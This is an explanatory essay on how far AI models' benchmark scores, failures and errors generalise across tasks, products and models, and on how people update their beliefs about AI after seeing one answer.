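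Krakauer also finds that after he removes the general component from five tests, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade one ability for another, for example knowledge for code. The average, at least, follows from arithmetic alone. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so after its removal each model's five scores add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five equally variable tests, this forces the average correlation to be −0.25.

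### How much of the correlation is release date

If a school gave all its pupils, aged five to eighteen, a reading test and a running race, it would find that the better readers were also the faster runners, because older children do better at both. Among the ten-year-olds alone, the link might be weak or absent.

Release dates could have the same effect on models. One benchmark in Epoch AI's data has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, combines many benchmarks into one capability score and finds that it correlates with release date at 0.88 across 757 models. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. A stricter check ranked models by their answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, and the median agreement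 between those rankings and the overall score was only 0.73.

To remove the trend over time, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then repeated the factor analysis on the differences from that line. A model that scored 66 when the line predicted 60 for its date would count as +6. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) and narrowly missed the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. When the analysis included only one setting per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

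When Krakauer removed the time trend from five tests taken by 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that study from 0.64 to 0.48.

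The correlation therefore shrinks but does not disappear when adjusted for release date. The smaller, adjusted figures are better for choosing between two chatbots released in the same month, because the larger ones partly reflect differences in age. The adjusted figures would mislead someone comparing a 2023 chatbot with a 2026 one, because the adjustment also removes real progress. In that case, the release dates alone are good evidence that the newer model will do better.

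The same problem affects comparisons with people. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries, compared with 90% in his own data on AI models and 79% in Zhu's. This gap does not establish that an AI model's abilities are more closely correlated than a person's, or that one failure is more revealing in a machine. People differ from one another far less than GPT-2 XL differs from Claude Opus 4.5, and a wider range of overall ability produces higher correlations. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks. The human figures come from cognitive tests, not from testing people on professional work in different fields, such as law and radiology.

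Factor analysis of either people or models has another limit. The ADeLe Team, researchers who build tests of AI abilities, point out that it detects only differences within the population tested. An ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, produces no factor. If every chatbot without a search function invented court decisions equally often, this serious failure would not affect any correlation between benchmarks.

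### The better model may still be bad

A correlation between benchmarks supports rank transfer, the inference that the better model in one domain will be the better one in another. It doesn't support level transfer, the inference that the error rate will be similar. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Right in domain A | Right in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% |
| Second | 90% | 30% |
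| Third | 85% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order in both domains, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But a buyer who saw the first model's 5% error rate in A and expected the same in B would be wrong, because its error rate there is 60%. Someone who saw the third model's 80% error rate in B might refuse to use it in A, where its error rate is 15%.

Performance in one domain can also predict the approximate scores in another without predicting how the models rank. If three models score 91, 90 and 89% in one domain and 89, 90 and 91% in another, the rank correlation is −1, but a prediction of 90% for each model in the second domain would be within one point of the actual score.

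This happens because a correlation doesn't change when someone adds the same number to every score in a domain, or multiplies them all by the same positive number. If a harder test lowers every model's score by 50 points, the correlation stays the same. Zhu begins by rescaling every benchmark so that its average is zero, which is normal in factor analysis and removes information about how high the scores were overall.

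Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, studied how 4,272 models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test, in 56 subjects from law to computer science. The median correlation between subjects was 0.92. But on every marketing question more than half the models were right, and on most questions in abstract algebra fewer than half were. About 98% of the models were variants that users had made from a small number of base models. This probably makes the correlation higher than it would be among independently built models, but the gap between marketing and algebra doesn't depend on it.

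Levels can be predicted, but only with some results from the second domain. In the invented table, someone who knows the first two models' scores in both domains can see that a five-point drop in A goes with a ten-point drop in B, and can correctly predict 20% for the third. Zhu's held-out test works this way. It hides one of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests, and predicts each model's score on it from that model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks. The prediction rule comes from other models whose scores on the hidden benchmark are known.

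A simple average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models on the hidden benchmark. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46%. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%, which suggests that the benchmarks measure something beyond one general ability. However, the three factors did worse than the average when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Even at 77%, the errors are sizeable. If models' scores on the banking benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical prediction would miss by almost 5. The predictors also included the other three work benchmarks, which made the test easier than predicting a new kind of work from academic tests alone.

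These results support the patient's assumption that a tool weak in one domain is likely to be weak in another. If she now gives that assumption a 75% chance instead of 50%, the error rate she should expect on drug questions rises from 15% to 17.5%. But a correlation can't provide the error rates that the worked example assumed for sound and poor tools. Those have to be measured by testing the tools on drug questions.

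### Which questions a model will miss

Correlations between benchmarks use each model's total score, so they can't predict which questions a model will get wrong. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists have enough data to predict that a chatbot will answer 81 of 100 drug questions correctly. They still don't know which 19 it will get wrong, so they can't tell whether it will answer a particular patient's question correctly. If the chatbot got a different 19 wrong, its total score and every correlation would stay the same.

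One way to predict whether an AI model will answer a question correctly is to combine the model's overall ability with the question's difficulty. Desai and colleagues fitted statistical models of this kind, but they estimated difficulty from how other AI models had answered the same question. That information is missing when a patient asks something new. Other AI models' results would also be a poor guide if different models tended to miss different questions.

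Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature*, estimate difficulty from the question itself. Their method, ADeLe (short for Annotated Demand Levels), has three steps:

1. Rate each question on 18 scales, which cover such demands as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A simple sum rates low on quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof rates high.
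2. Give the model many rated questions, and find the level on each scale at which it succeeds half the time. These 18 levels form its ability profile.
3. Rate a new question in the same way, and compare its demands with the profile to estimate the chance that the model will get it right.

Under this approach, whether a model's failure on a legal question is evidence about how it will do on a medical one depends on what the two questions require. The patient's ibuprofen question needs some medical knowledge and little reasoning. A question about how five drugs interact in someone with kidney disease needs much more of both, so a model that handles the ibuprofen question may fail this one. The ratings describe what a question requires, which may differ from how hard people find it.

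The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes a test set of 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers predicted how likely each of 15 models was to answer a question correctly, and measured these predictions by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that, for two randomly chosen questions, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave a higher chance of success to the one it got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The ADeLe Team reports scores of 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks that the predictor had not seen.

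Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model), not the share of forecasts that were correct. On unfamiliar tasks, which are closer to the patient's situation, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84. Given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, the predictor would therefore misjudge which is which about 15% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but a hospital could not use it to decide which answers to leave unchecked.

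The ratings also explain why studies of the same ability can reach opposite conclusions. Microsoft reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test and below 15% on a demanding one, even though both are called reasoning tests. A success rate for "reasoning" is therefore as incomplete as one for "medicine". The 15 models in the study include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which today's best models far surpass, and the ADeLe Team have called for a new version of the scales. More capable models would have different profiles, and only new tests can show whether predictions for them would be as accurate.

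### When the same task goes differently

All these methods assume that a model has a stable success rate on a task. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases, that assumption is often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in twelve ways. One was consistency between repeated runs, which they found to be low, and several others concerned small changes to the task.

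To test robustness, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, then divided the success rate on the new wordings by the original rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time when customers write "cancel my subscription" and 60% when they write "end my plan" scores 0.75. The researchers also made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. So even a success rate measured on exactly the right task may not hold for customers who phrase their requests differently from the testers.

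Rabanser and colleagues also had agents rate their confidence after each task, and used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated successes from failures. In customer service, recent models generally did better on this measure than older ones, but in general assistant work they did not, and some of the newest did worse. A company that had learned to trust an agent's confidence ratings for flight bookings would therefore have little reason to trust them for web research.

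Across 24 months of new models, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in assistant work. These results come from only two benchmarks, and the customer-service benchmark had 26 tasks after the researchers excluded 24 with errors, such as wrong answer keys. Those errors had made agents look overconfident by marking confident, correct answers wrong.

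Rabanser and colleagues accept that greater capability would solve the reliability problem if it produced a model that was always right, since that model would also be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Until one is, they argue, the reliability a user needs depends on who checks the work. An agent that handles 90% of refunds correctly and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a clerk who reviews every refund, but an airline shouldn't let it pay customers on its own.

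## How people generalise from one task to another

People who use a chatbot guess what it can do from the answers they have seen and from how hard each task looks to them. Suppose the patient asks her chatbot how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and it gets the number wrong, as ChatGPT once did. She may conclude that a tool that can't count three letters shouldn't advise her about tablets. She would be right to worry if a pharmacist had made that mistake, but whether she should worry about a chatbot depends on whether the tasks that people find easy are also easy for AI.

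### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalisation function", their term for the rule by which someone who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about how it will answer another. Participants in their survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and estimated the chance for the first question again. Any difference between the two estimates was the effect of seeing that answer. The survey named no particular model, so participants couldn't go by a product's reputation.

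The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law and business to logic puzzles. In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used it to help choose most of the later pairs. As a result, the 18,972 judgements they collected contain many more changes of mind than random pairs would have produced. The judgements are good evidence of what people generalise from, but not of how often people generalise in everyday use.

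BERT learned to predict which beliefs would change, using the text of the two questions and whether the earlier answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor given only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect beliefs about arithmetic. People also seemed to take difficulty into account. A right answer to a simple question about colours would hardly affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

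Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference is reasonable if people expect most answers to be right, as in the earlier example of sound and poor tools. The percentages also measure only how often beliefs changed, not by how much, so they don't establish that people overreact to errors.

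Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of whether people predict other people better than they predict AI. It used school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and participants knew that the answers came from either a person or an AI but not which. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Their confidence was a less consistent guide to the AI's answers. The test covered two topics and 585 pairs of questions, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people judge AI by rules they learned from judging people.

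### When the better model does worse

If people choose which tasks to give a model, its success rate in use depends on what they think it can do as well as on its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is therefore at least as good as the first on every question.

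Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She tries the first model, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it the 100 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. She then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it can do any mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%.

The second model still solved twice as many problems, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer hurts her as much as a right one helps, the 100 wrong answers cancel out the 100 extra right ones, and the models are equally useful. If a wrong answer hurts her more than that, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

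To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their performance. If *b* is the chance people give a model of answering a question correctly, a correct answer adds *b* to the model's score and a wrong answer adds α(1 − *b*), where α is the weight given to errors. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). At α = 1, a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At α = 99, a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

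Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, but their evidence is weak. They divide each model's score by the highest score it could have had. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on the questions the model got wrong, and a model gains nothing by having fewer of them. The scores at that threshold imply that people would have expected success slightly over 60% of the time on the questions each model missed, and a percentage point or two more often for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. BERT also estimated these expectations, for 500 sampled pairs of questions, because nobody in the survey was choosing tasks for GPT-4. The result suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were at least as hard to foresee as a weaker model's, but it doesn't show that a cautious user would have run into more of them.

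Some of the mistakes would have surprised almost anyone. For example, the model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing where after football teammates swapped positions, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle about the same team.

### Why an easy mistake is damning

A teacher learns more about a pupil's ability from seeing them get 7 + 5 wrong than from seeing them fail a hard geometry problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the reasoning behind this the Ability Model. It places everyone on a single scale of ability and every task on a single scale of difficulty. Abler people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder tasks. The model also assumes that as tasks get easier, abler people's failure rate falls by a larger proportion than weaker people's.

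With invented numbers, suppose that half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak:

| What the teacher sees | How often with a strong pupil | How often with a weak pupil | Chance the pupil is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, wrong | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| Hard question, wrong | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Easy question, right | 99% | 80% | 45% |
| Hard question, right | 40% | 10% | 20% |

An easy mistake is damning because strong pupils hardly ever make it. A hard success is impressive because weak pupils rarely manage it.

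Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty a person perceives for AI as λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for AI), where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). A person with a high λ will apply the table to a chatbot. This goes wrong if capable chatbots also fail some questions that people find easy, because a mistake on an easy question is then much weaker evidence that a chatbot is poor.

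To test for projection, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest.

One group of 222 participants then predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on various problems, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Neither group knew about the other. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, the expected success rate fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Its true rate was about 80% throughout, so they overestimated it on easy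 problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The participants also saw one success or failure and could revise a prediction about another problem. As the Ability Model implies, failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than failure on a hard one. This difference was smaller for AI than for people. In the paper's regression, when the failed problem was easier by 68 points, the gap between the easy and hard sets, the estimate fell by a further 5 points for ChatGPT and 11 points for a person. People therefore apply to AI only part of the reasoning they use for other people.

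### Choosing the AI for everything

Someone who believes in a single scale of ability will tend to use an AI tool for everything or for nothing. If it beats people at hard problems, they will infer that it has more ability and should beat people at easy problems too. A user who sees it lose to people at easy problems will not try it on hard ones, and so will never see evidence that it does those better.

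Dreyfuss and Raux tested the first of these mistakes with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so it was best to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Each participant assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw each result. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set.

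About half of the 117 participants saw a human-like AI called Morgan, which appeared to type out its answers. The others saw the same performance from a "black box", which the instructions described without any human touches. In the Morgan group, 34% finally chose the AI for both sets and 55% chose the best plan. In the black-box group, 15% chose the AI for both sets and 73% chose the best plan.

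The black box also made participants less optimistic about the AI from the start, which could by itself explain why fewer of them chose it for everything. However, the difference was about as large after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. In an earlier round with 309 participants, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share who chose the best plan was no higher. The researchers attribute this to many participants misjudging which problems people find hard, so for the second round the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

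Over-adoption did little harm here. Out of 20 problems, the best plan would solve 14.4 on average, giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2, and giving everything to people would solve only 10.1. The researchers chose the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how common over-adoption is elsewhere. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because it suggests that presenting a tool as a person encourages people to judge it as one.

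### Absurd mistakes and reasonable ones

The third experiment used a real product called Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who misheard the question would be more likely to give the first.

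Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of such failures from Dewey's records. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 parents or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two failures, which were reasonable for half the participants and unreasonable for the rest. The unreasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after the reasonable failures and 39% after the unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second used Dewey in the following three weeks, so the figures for use are much less certain than those for trust.

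The researchers argue that these parents drew too much from how absurd a mistake looked. Dewey picks the answer that matches best by its own measure of similarity, which differs from a person's, and most of its answers are useful. This is a good argument about Dewey, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots that make absurd mistakes are generally worse than chatbots that make reasonable ones. A parent who knows nothing about how Dewey works can only judge it by what is true of chatbots in general. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They say that it "could be entirely rational" for users with little information, depending on how closely AI performance follows how hard tasks are for people.

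Absurd mistakes have the advantage of being easy to notice. A parent who asks a chatbot about car seats and gets an answer about baby food knows at once to look elsewhere. A wrong but plausible dose of infant paracetamol may do more harm without reducing the parent's trust in the chatbot.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI failure today

The flat line in the mathematics experiment came from testing one model on school problems in 2023. In most of the more recent measurements, how hard a task is for people does predict whether AI will fail at it, but only weakly.

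van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. One set of clues describes a football coach, a drink like eggnog, and a lawyer, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three people attempted each puzzle, and human scores ranged from 49.5% to 61%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8%. Accuracy generally rose with agreement among the human solvers, so the two kinds of difficulty are related. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that had defeated all three people. Together these figures imply that it solved about 93% of the puzzles that at least one person had solved. Its error rate was thus about four times as high on the puzzles that nobody solved, although it still got most of them right.

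Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, had much better data on human difficulty. They had results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and several Qwen3 models, none of which was the strongest of its time. The rank correlation between how many players missed a word and how often a model missed it was between 0.28 and 0.42. This means that if more people missed one word than another, that word would also be harder for the model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

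The exceptions were extreme, with 83% to 91% of players finding "data", "loll" and "acai" while the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the words' unusual spelling, which makes a language model unlikely to produce them even though they are valid. If they are right, such a failure is weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks that don't depend on spelling. The patient's strawberry question similarly tests whether the chatbot can deal with individual letters, which her question about ibuprofen does not.

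In some work, how hard people find a task may be no guide to how well an AI tool will do it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade schoolchildren's short written answers, reports that the models did not reliably do worse where human graders disagreed with one another, and that they could do badly on answers that people graded consistently. However, disagreement between graders is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it can also come from a vague marking scheme.

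Language models make a related mistake about people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how difficult questions were for students differed systematically from the students' actual results. Larger models did not reliably do better, and they tended to agree with one another instead of with the students. According to the paper, one reason is that models can't suppress their own knowledge to simulate a student who lacks it.

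These results support a moderate amount of projection. Taking human difficulty into account would have helped predict GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on the Dutch puzzles. But someone who projected fully would have expected it to fail every puzzle that nobody solved, and would have been badly surprised by "loll".

They also help separate the two older studies' findings about AI from their findings about people. GPT-4's last place among eight models at the 99% threshold and ChatGPT's failure on a fifth of easy school problems are results from models that are now obsolete. A model that can prove open conjectures in geometric analysis would presumably solve nearly all of those easy problems. Participants who expected 65% on the hardest problems would then be even further from the truth, but they would no longer overestimate performance on the easy ones.

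The findings about beliefs don't depend on how good the models were. People expected less of AI on problems they found hard themselves, and they inferred more from failures on easy problems than from failures on hard ones. These habits could still change with experience. ChatGPT had been public for less than two years when Dreyfuss and Raux's last participants took part, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they understand the models better.

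### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Chatbot users often switch from one kind of task to another in the same conversation. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what users expect of the AI when they switch. They gave 240 American adults three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The AI assistant was a simulation whose answers the researchers had written in advance, so the results don't depend on any particular model. It was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions.

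Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. After that, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. They also gave an estimate before each new task.

Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Participants' beliefs also affected how often they let the AI answer. They did so more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves.

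Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required change by asking each participant what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose a participant starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, her belief should fall to 54% under Bayes' rule, but a typical participant's would fall only to about 57%. Some of this shortfall may be an artefact, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and random error in the calculated changes would make participants' response to them look weaker than it was.

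People have reason to carry some of their belief about a model from one task to another, because real models' scores on different kinds of task are correlated. The median correlation in Epoch AI's comparison is 0.68. If scores on two tasks are equally spread out and have that correlation, someone who raises her estimate of a model by 10 points on one task should raise it by about 7 points on the other. Among models of similar age and size the correlation is lower, but even at 0.4 she should raise it by 4 points. Biswas and colleagues treat carry-over as irrational because they think a rational user would start each unrelated task afresh, but a carry-over of 3 to 4 points is not a sign of irrationality. It was unhelpful in this experiment only because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance, which participants could not have known.

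The true carry-over may also be smaller than 3 to 4 points, because some people are more optimistic about AI than others and will give higher estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant, but this is a weak test because there were only two starting beliefs per person.

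The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether a participant had just seen the AI get 30% or 90% right. That 60-point difference in accuracy changed the participant's starting belief about the next task by only about 5 points.

It is hard to say how large the effect should have been. An assistant that gets 30% right on grammar may be a weak assistant, or every assistant may do badly on grammar. Only a weak assistant is a reason to expect worse travel plans, and the participants couldn't tell whether theirs was weak because they had seen only one.

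## When one product's failure is evidence about another

One product's failure is evidence about another to the extent that both share the cause of the failure. When the patient switches to another company's chatbot, she may still be using the same model, because many companies rent a model from the firm that trained it and build their own product around it. Products with different models can still share training data, a supplier or a method.

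If a chatbot invents court decisions because it writes references without looking them up, other chatbots that work the same way will probably do so too, whether they use the same language model or a different one. A legal research tool that looks up every citation may not make this mistake, even if it uses the model that failed. Products can also share failures for other reasons. A false claim about a drug, if it is common on the web, can get into the training data of unconnected companies. A supplier that tests its products carelessly may sell both an unreliable chatbot and an unreliable scan reader, even if they share no code.

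The patient can rarely find out which of these things two products share, so how much she can infer about one from the other's failure depends partly on how similar different models' mistakes generally are. Researchers have measured this similarity for language models.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

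Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy made a bigger difference on the first leaderboard, where agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Someone who switches between good models from different companies may therefore see many of the same errors.

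Products from different sellers can also have a hidden connection. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Two people who are both wrong will also tend to choose the same option, but neither leaderboard tested people for comparison. Mistakes in the answer key may also account for some of the agreement, because models that all give the true answer would then count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real errors.

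Newer models show even more agreement in one field of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But they don't all fail on the same questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions and all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one other model correctly answered about five in six of the questions the best one missed.

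A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model is right, and taking a majority vote doesn't help much. The majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were unrelated. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but it takes this from a 2014 study instead of putting the same questions to people. An election upset makes every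 sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with more surprises would produce higher correlations for people as well. The gap is large enough to suggest that these models' errors are more alike than people's, but the comparison can't show by how much.

Shared mistakes also weaken the checks that companies add to their products. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and its maker adds a second model that approves an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If the second model is also wrong on ten of those 20 questions, and picks the same wrong answer as the chatbot on 60% of the ten, six errors get through. If it picked at random among three wrong options, about three would. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked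 their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

They also simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. An applicant rejected by one employer's tool should therefore expect worse odds with the next employer's tool. However, some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been poorly qualified, so the 20% doesn't measure how many the models wrongly excluded.

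### The same model in a different product

Two products built on the same model may not fail at the same tasks, because the software around the model affects what it can do. According to ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November 2026 on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The model could therefore do the tasks it failed on the standard setup, but a customer whose product resembles that setup would still see those failures.

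A verdict on AI based on one model's failure can also go out of date. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% a year and a half later. Someone who dismissed AI for this kind of puzzle in 2025 would have been right about o3, but that opinion no longer holds. The date of a failure is often easier to find than its cause, so it is one of the first things to check.

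How long a verdict stays valid depends on whether anyone has fixed the cause of the failure. A product that checks every citation against court records has dealt with the invented citations seen in *Mata v. Avianca*, but its model may still misunderstand the cases it finds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found errors that had nothing to do with invented citations, and in October 2026 the best model still missed nearly one question in ten. The paper tested models, not the research products that companies sell to lawyers. A product that looks up the relevant statute might do much better, and testing it would show whether it does.

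### How people generalise from one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on what people conclude when they hear about a failure in a government office. In the first, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, until a new calculation cut this to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had.

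The first group then rated how likely it was that an algorithm in Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group answered the same question about a person in Kentucky. Three more experiments followed the same plan with other failures:

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
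| 1b: social security | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c: benefit fraud | 202 people with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2: unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The differences are modest. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 to 65% of the time. But the effect appeared in every experiment of this kind, including the one with technology workers. In the second study, participants who scored higher on a test of knowledge about AI showed the effect just as strongly.

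Longoni and colleagues explain this by saying that people tend to see members of a group they don't belong to as all alike, and that they treat algorithms as such a group. In the second study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. These ratings statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms similar to be consistent with their prediction.

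A bigger problem is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, the ratings can't show how much anyone's opinion changed. Participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes with benefits. To address this, the researchers told everyone in the second study that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. But they did not give separate rates for algorithms and people, so participants could still have believed that algorithms made most of the errors.

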